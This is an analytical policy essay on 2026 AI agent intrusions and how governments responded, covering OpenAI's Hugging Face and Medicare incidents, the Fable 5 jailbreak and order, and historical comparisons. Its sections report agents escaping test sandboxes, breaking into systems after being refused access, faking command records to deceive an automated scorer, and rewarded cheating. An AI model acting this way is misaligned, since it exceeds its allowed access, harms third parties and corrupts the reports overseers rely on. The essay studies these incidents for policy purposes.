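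Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but calls the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

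The "outlier" description is hard to reconcile with the rest of OpenAI's report. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent. The ExploitGym paper had said that some tasks might be impossible, and agents had been exchanging messages since May. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and that cheating had increased during training. These conditions all existed weeks before the attack, so carelessness explains more of the evidence than bad luck does.

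To decide whether OpenAI was legally negligent, a court would ask what a reasonable developer would have done, and no industry standard existed for a thousand agents secretly working together. OpenAI also acted on some of the warnings. In early July it shut down the compromised software store, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Other senior staff who might have stopped the tests did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

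Intent is the hardest explanation to assess. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its models to attack Hugging Face. But if a human employee had written that an attack was unethical and then joined it, we would call the act deliberate. Someone who calls the agents' attack deliberate will probably not be satisfied with a more secure sandbox, because the next model might find another way out.

### How much depended on OpenAI

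Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their account is more independent than the company's, but OpenAI supplied nearly all the evidence and set many of the conditions. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and was limited to seven agreed questions. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they mark.

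The three investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. They could not run the research prototype themselves. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents wrote and did, and from a copy of the main message board.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, they chose 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of relevant activity on the board. This is good evidence that OpenAI had not handed over a flattering selection of transcripts. But OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the board, so the check could not have revealed anything missing from both.

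The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, they had made it look as if they ran one command when they had run another. The cases the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents' recorded reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. The investigators might have missed more careful deception.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read most of the text. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

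The most reliable parts of the record are those that reflect badly on OpenAI. A company gains nothing by falsely confessing that its models attacked another firm, so we can be confident that OpenAI's models did. Its reassuring claims deserve more caution. For example, OpenAI reports that its models became more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it added the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. That figure may be accurate, but it comes from the company's own experiments after the incident, which the independent investigation did not cover.

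METR has called for more thorough investigations that look for root causes. According to The Decoder, these would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would work, which could take weeks or months. A government that wanted to act while the public was still alarmed would probably have to do so before such an investigation was finished.

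### An intrusion that the victim did not notice

Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, but the Australian government never detected an intrusion into its own systems. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine asked for data that an Australian health agency would not release. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and read non-public files. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated data and no individual medical histories.

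OpenAI discovered the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal only because of the Hugging Face attack. The company had begun a wide review of its models' past activity after July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. If Hugging Face had not noticed its own intruder, Australia might never have heard about the Medicare intrusion.

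OpenAI told the Australian government about the intrusion on 10 September, 84 days after it happened and 30 days after discovering it. The company sent an email to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents that the government released to parliament, shows that staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. The public learned of the intrusion on 24 September.

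The email's wording may have contributed to the delay. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and explained that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions. This was accurate, but it presented the event mainly as a weakness in Australia's server that called for a software repair. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese focused on the agent, saying that it "didn't accept no for an answer". His description fits the same facts but raises the question of whether OpenAI can control its agents.

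The responsible company was known, but it was unclear what the law could do about it. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing their existing laws against computer intrusion. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, however, the agent broke no current law, and the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

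Laws against hacking generally require that a person knew the access was unauthorised. The agent was refused access and got around the refusal, but no OpenAI employee appears to have known this at the time. A prosecutor would have to treat the agent's behaviour as the company's or find an offence based on carelessness. Australia has considered a new offence of failing to prevent such acts, which would not require proof that anyone at the company intended them.

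Outsiders still know little about the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the government published its review's recommendations but not its findings, so most of what the public knows about why the agent acted still comes from OpenAI.

Developers can report incidents faster when they watch their agents as they work. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors tests in real time and raises an alarm if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), he said this had allowed OpenAI to notify the New South Wales government of another improper access within 48 hours.

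### Misconfigured tests at other developers

Jose and Thomas report that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents entered outside systems. Anthropic's case is the best documented. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported in July 2026 that the tests had been misconfigured and that the intrusions dated back to April. Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item that gives few details.

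"Misconfigured test" is a causal story as well. It attributes the incident to a setting that an engineer got wrong and can correct, so it calls for only a small remedy. This may be true but incomplete, because a wrong setting explains how a model could reach a real company, but not why the model went on to attack it. The model might have had no information showing that the target was real, or it might have had clear signs and continued anyway. An outsider would need the test instructions and transcripts, which the developer holds, to determine which happened.

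Several similar incidents within a few months also make it less likely that each was an isolated mistake. Testing practices may be poor across the industry, newer models may exploit small errors that earlier models would not have exploited, or both. Either problem would justify rules for all frontier developers rather than a penalty for one.

Developers also decide how hard to look for such incidents. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same Australian committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to verify this. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that when Australia's agent incident became public, developers could also decide whether to disclose what they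 found.

The public record consists of intrusions that victims noticed or developers chose to report. A company that searches its logs thoroughly and reports what it finds will look more dangerous than one that does neither. If governments punish developers according to the number of known incidents, they could discourage the searches needed to trace incidents.

### Which incidents would be easiest to trace

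The incidents that frighten the public most are often hard to trace to a developer, because more people and equipment come between the developer and the harm. A biological attack is the clearest example. In 2001 someone killed five people by mailing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and the FBI did not name the scientist it held responsible until 2008. If the attacker had used a chatbot, investigators would also have had to recover the conversations and show that the advice made a difference. A developer might have records of the conversations if an attacker used its service, but not if the attacker downloaded a model and ran it privately.

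Incidents in financial markets are hard to trace to a single cause because many automated systems react to one another. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, which centred on one large sale. In 2015, prosecutors charged a British trader with contributing to the crash. If several trading firms used agents built on the same AI model, investigators would have to separate the model's contribution from the firms' instructions and the behaviour of everyone else in the market.

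The ratings below are judgements rather than measurements, based on these cases and on research into how people perceive risk. A high rating for attribution means that investigators could easily connect the incident to a developer.

| Type of incident | Salience | Attribution | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent intrusion | Low to medium | High with the developer's cooperation, otherwise low | There is little to see unless a service stops. The victim's logs may lead to a server, but the developer's records are usually needed to identify the model and explain its behaviour. |
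| AI-assisted biological attack | Very high | Low | People dread disease and can't see exposure. Investigators must find the attacker, then show that a model gave help the attacker could not easily have got elsewhere. |
| Market disruption | Medium to high | Low | Losses make news immediately, but prices also crash without AI. Many firms' systems interact, and each firm can blame the others. |
| Infrastructure failure | High | Low to medium | Households notice at once when power or water stops. Old equipment, human error and ordinary hackers are plausible rival causes, and the operator may have bought its AI through a contractor. |
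| Model theft | Low | Medium | A copied file has no visible victims. The developer can identify its own model if it notices the theft and admits it, but may not know the thief. If someone later does harm with the copy, the developer can blame the thief. |
| Laboratory demonstration | Low | High | Researchers choose the model, record its behaviour and can repeat the test. Nobody is hurt, however, and the developer can argue that the set-up was unrealistic. |

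## Why governments hesitate to act against their own leading firms

Even when everyone agrees which developer caused an incident, its government still has to decide whether to restrain it. The politicians who decide will compare what they could lose by acting with what they could lose by doing nothing. In simplified form, they will act if

p × B > C

where p is the chance that similar harm happens again while they are in office, B is the blame they would then get for having done nothing, and C is the political cost of acting now. A danger may be very likely over twenty years and still count for little, because the chance that it strikes before the next election is small.

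For frontier developers, C is large. A restriction can destroy great wealth. When the US government acted against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in June 2026, investors valued the company at $965 billion and it was preparing to list its shares. Governments also depend on what the developers make. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given a powerful model called Mythos to American firms that run critical infrastructure, so that they could fix flaws in their software before hackers found them. Withdrawing the model would interrupt that work. Officials also worry that foreign rivals will catch up during any pause, and lobbyists encourage this worry. Finally, the state may have to defend its decision in court for years, as Germany did after its nuclear exit.

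The costs of restricting a leading firm come soon after the decision and fall on people who know whom to blame, while the people whom a restriction saves from an accident never find out that it saved them.

### What voters reward

Voters could correct this imbalance by rewarding politicians who prevent disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters don't. They combined the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in more than 3,000 counties with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. Their model is roughly

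vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share.

For damage and both kinds of spending, the model uses the logarithm of the amount per person over the three years before the election. The county and year effects serve the same purpose as the state and year effects in the study of mass shootings and gun laws.

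Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Relief won votes only when individuals received the money directly. Grants to local governments for work such as clearing debris had no detectable effect.

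The preparedness spending that voters ignored was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The $7 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that allows anything from under $2 to about $13, but even the low end exceeds the cost. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

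Voters may ignore prevention because they prefer money that they receive personally. This fits the results better than the explanation that prevention's benefits arrive after the next election, since voters also ignored projects that the government began and finished within one presidential term.

A government might therefore gain more votes by compensating the victims of an AI accident than by passing a licensing law that prevents one. But the study doesn't cover action against a company, and voters can see that kind of action and may enjoy it. After Fukushima, for example, closing reactors helped Merkel's party keep its supporters. A politician's incentive to restrain a developer is probably strongest just after an accident has frightened people.

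### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

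The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash, but instead ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, according to an analysis that a House of Representatives committee published a year later. The FAA let the planes keep flying because it expected pilots to cope until the fix was ready.

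Boeing was one of America's largest exporters, and the FAA relied on Boeing's own employees to do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. Any government that tests frontier AI models with the developer's help is in a similar position.

After the second crash, foreign regulators grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. China acted on 11 March, and Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump that day to vouch for the plane, and the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding it. Canada grounded the plane on the morning of 13 March, and the United States followed that afternoon. The FAA cited evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite data, which showed that the two flights had moved in similar ways.

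The second crash made it much harder to blame the airline. After the first, Boeing's defenders could point to Lion Air's maintenance and crew, but now a different airline had lost a nearly new aircraft in much the same way. The second crash also undermined the FAA's estimate of fifteen crashes over several decades, or about one every two or three years, in a fleet that would grow to thousands. Fewer than 400 of the planes were flying in March 2019, so a second crash within five months should have been very unlikely.

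The foreign groundings also changed the politics, because once the aircraft could not fly in most of the world, an American grounding did Boeing little further harm, while refusing one endangered the FAA's reputation. China had grounded it without waiting for the satellite data. That data and the foreign pressure arrived within three days, so it's hard to say which mattered more.

Foreign regulators would have less influence over an AI developer's home government than over an aircraft maker's. If they banned a model from their markets, the developer would lose revenue but could go on selling the model at home. An aircraft, by contrast, is much less useful to an international airline if it can't land abroad.

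### Volkswagen at home and abroad

The German government did not treat Volkswagen severely, even though the company was clearly responsible for cheating on emissions tests. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen admitted this and said about 11 million cars worldwide were affected.

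In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and accepted $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. In Germany, the vehicle authority ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars within a month, and most needed only new software. The federal government did not fine the company, and in December 2016 the European Commission opened proceedings against Germany for failing to penalise Volkswagen. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018. The money went to the state of Lower Saxony, which held a fifth of Volkswagen's voting shares.

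Volkswagen employed more than a quarter of a million people in Germany, which gave politicians there an obvious reason for leniency. But American law also set large penalties for each car and made it easy for owners to sue together, while German law did neither. Comparing how the two countries treated Volkswagen therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to favouritism.

Comparing Volkswagen with the nuclear industry is perhaps more telling, since Angela Merkel was chancellor in both cases. Her government shut reactors within days of an accident in Japan. Exhaust fumes harm people gradually and caused no comparable panic, and no large party stood to win an election by campaigning against Volkswagen. Like the FAA after the first 737 MAX crash, the German authorities preferred a repair that kept the product in use.

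### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 went to the general public, and its safeguards included smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Three days later the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both versions.

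Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

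| Date in June–July 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Anthropic has taken both models offline |
| 14 June | Senior Anthropic engineers are in Washington for talks |
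| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Lutnick's letter required a government licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody, although the letter had not told it to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

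Anthropic objected publicly the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

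Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion.

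David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave a much graver account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic denied refusing to resolve the problem. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders had little basis for judging between the two accounts.

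The legal basis was weak. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export needs a licence. It had often used such letters to block sales of chip technology to China. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from all countries.

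It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Export law covers "releasing" technology to a foreigner, even on American soil. But someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but he points out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover it.

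These doubts had little practical effect. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied within five hours. Another company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. An official who can make a company comply immediately may get what he wants before a court can rule.

Anthropic's engineers spent much of the suspension in technical talks with the government. According to Axios, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency rejected the company's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

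The government got promises as well as a repair. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. The company also offered earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for government research. The government thus used a binding access restriction to obtain mostly voluntary commitments.

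The policy lag was about a day, compared with 148 days for Germany's nuclear law. Nobody had reported any harm from the jailbreak, and most people heard of it only after Fable had disappeared, so it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It was closer to a warning shot that showed what the model might do if misused. It led to action because it reached a few officials who could act without persuading anyone else.

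### The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6

Before the dispute with Anthropic was over, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI agreed and at first offered GPT-5.6 only to around 20 government-approved organisations, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports.

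Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the testing, but CNA quotes him as saying, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." After further government tests, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July.

It is debatable whether the government coerced OpenAI. A White House official told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that companies need no permission to release a model, and pointed to a 2 June executive order in which Trump ruled out mandatory licences. OpenAI's commitment was therefore formally voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen the government take its competitor Anthropic's best models off the market, and a person familiar with the Anthropic order had already called it "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI had also begun working with officials before that order, so fear may not have been its only reason for agreeing.

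The request applied to OpenAI's customers, not to OpenAI itself. No limit on customers could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face two days after the general release, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out, some of them running on GPT-5.6.

### How much the earlier quarrel mattered

Anthropic was already in conflict with the Trump administration, so its treatment may be a poor guide to how the government would treat a company in favour. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and declared it a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American business. The label kept Anthropic's products out of military work, including work by contractors.

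Courts have since disagreed about the label, which the government had applied under two separate laws. In August a California judge struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse military tasks, and held that the company's motives for doing so were irrelevant (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic has challenged that ruling (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

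The California decision makes it easier to believe that hostility also affected the June export controls, though neither ruling concerned them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one official recalled that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" and that those who had wanted to give it a chance now regretted it. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness, but the developers of those models received no such order.

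There is also evidence that security officials had their own concerns. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. Relations had improved in the spring, when Anthropic consulted security agencies about who should have access to Mythos, but worsened again after it gave access to a foreign telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it cut off that company soon after the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, Herrera and Nolan write, citing the *Washington Post*.

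Security concerns probably explain why the government wanted limits on both companies' models. The best evidence is the request to OpenAI, because Altman was on good terms with Trump and still had to limit his model. Officials also answered the experts' letter by arguing that weaker models did not become as dangerous as Mythos when someone bypassed their safeguards.

Distrust better explains why Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply while OpenAI had weeks of discussion. An official who thinks a company is dishonest has less reason to spend time negotiating with it. He also takes little political risk by punishing a company that the president's allies already dislike. Timing may also have played a part, since Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not.

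### When reluctance gives way

The table compares these decisions. The entries are judgements, and "cost" means the political cost to the people who decided.

| Decision | Authority | Easy to reverse? | Safety or security case | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding the 737 MAX after the first crash | Clear | Yes | Disputed | High, because the US would have acted alone | No grounding |
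| Grounding it after the second crash | Clear | Yes | Strong | Lower, because others had already acted | Grounding within three days |
| Penalising Volkswagen in Germany | Available, but weaker than in the US | No | Weak, because the harm was gradual | High, because of jobs | Quick recall, late fine |
| Restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Doubtful, but usable at once | Yes | Strong, in officials' view | Low, because of the earlier quarrel | Restriction within about a day |

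The 737 MAX allows the cleanest comparison, because the FAA had the same power and considered grounding the plane after each crash. The strength of the safety argument for grounding and the downsides of acting on it changed between the two crashes. A usable power and a reversible measure were therefore not enough to overcome the agency's reluctance.

The Anthropic order shows how useful an existing power can be, even one that may not survive in court. Officials were able to act on 12 June by adapting a licensing rule and sending a letter. A power that had only been proposed would have required a new law, which Congress would have needed months to pass.

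A narrow measure is easier to defend because it hurts fewer people. The order covered two models and left Anthropic's others on sale, so most customers could switch to a slightly weaker one. Officials could also easily withdraw the order if they had overreacted. The 737 MAX returned to service after twenty months and Fable after less than three weeks, whereas Volkswagen could not expect to recover its fine.

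A security justification let officials act without explaining themselves in public, and it suited an administration that disliked regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* contrasts the directive with the government's earlier boasts about removing constraints on AI companies. Trump could present the directive as protecting the country from foreign enemies more easily than he could have presented a consumer safety law that way.

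Four well-known decisions are a poor sample, and the same conditions may have been present in many cases where governments did nothing. These conditions also favour limited action over a long halt to training, which would be broad, expensive for the developer and hard to justify by a single flaw that engineers can repair. The Commerce Department ended its control over Fable after eighteen days, once Anthropic had trained a new classifier and made some promises, and no law required the next developer to do the same.

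## What governments did after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three companies' systems. Over the next four months, members of Congress opened investigations and introduced bills, President Trump dismissed calls for new rules, and the opposition won control of Congress. By early December, no federal law or order had restricted a developer because of these intrusions.

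Nobody chose the 2026 intrusions for their outcome, so they don't have the selection bias that affects the famous focusing events. But they are a single case, and the record covers less than five months.

### From the first bills to the Senate hearing

Legislators responded within days. On 21 July Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to test frontier models before release and set up a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill would also let the government shut down or restrict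 risky models.

Such a power is among the strongest state responses, along with orders to halt. It would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it ended.

The political reaction was strongest in September, two months after the attack. METR and Redwood Research had published their investigation on 26 August. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, announced an investigation of OpenAI. He gave the company until 1 October to hand over internal communications and explain its leaders' decisions (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

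In his letter, Hawley cited the warnings from Anthropic's researchers as well as the attack, so we can't attribute the investigation to the attack alone. The public may find it easier to understand an employee quitting over a danger than a report on 70,000 messages between agents.

Other senators made demands in the same week. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

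On 15 September, three Republicans and seven Democrats in the House wrote to the leaders of both parties. They called the incidents "warning shots" and asked for legislation on oversight, security and transparency. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, they argued that Congress could not rely on risky testing by developers or let developers choose which incidents to report.

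The Republican leadership had already rejected this. Common Dreams reports that two days before the letter, Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people building it. The next day Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and that restrictions could help China. The House then left for its election recess a day early, after Johnson cancelled a day of votes, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. It would not return until November, so it could not pass any legislation in the weeks when its members were most alarmed.

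Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI" on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. Senators and witnesses discussed liability at length, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said existing negligence and product-liability law might already cover some cases, but that courts would take time to sort out the confusion. For agents that cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, he suggested strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was careless. The attack on Hugging Face caused no injuries, so this proposal might not have covered it.

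The senators disagreed about China, but not along party lines. Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not do the same. Joni Ernst, a Republican, was sure that China would not pause. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group sought an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Although a private group brought the case, the order, if granted, would bind OpenAI more firmly than anything Congress or the White House had done by then.

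### Promises and pauses

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Forbes, in *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but the government cannot enforce it in court.

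The president signed this accord two weeks after ridiculing guardrails, so he may have felt some pressure to respond. The accord let him act visibly without restricting anyone. But the White House had begun negotiating voluntary standards with the developers before the attack, under a June executive order. It sent them a draft in July, and some agreement was likely even without the attack.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating AI developers. An FTC official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it may not have been a response to the attack, despite the timing.

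The developers stopped more work than the government did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted cybersecurity tests with outside partners and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

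OpenAI, not a government, decided what to pause and could resume whenever it was satisfied with its own safeguards. The pauses could also help either side of the debate over regulation, since opponents can cite them as proof that developers behave responsibly, and supporters can reply that pausing evidently did not ruin any developer.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk expressed support. A company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals has a reason to welcome a rule that binds them all. The government could therefore have restrained the industry with less resistance than usual from the leading companies, which makes Trump's refusal harder to explain by lobbying alone.

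### An election about data centres

In the elections of 3 November, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that voters appear to have given legislators a mandate to address AI, and cites an NBC exit poll. In that poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, according to *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin). Seventy-six percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more to voters than data centres did.

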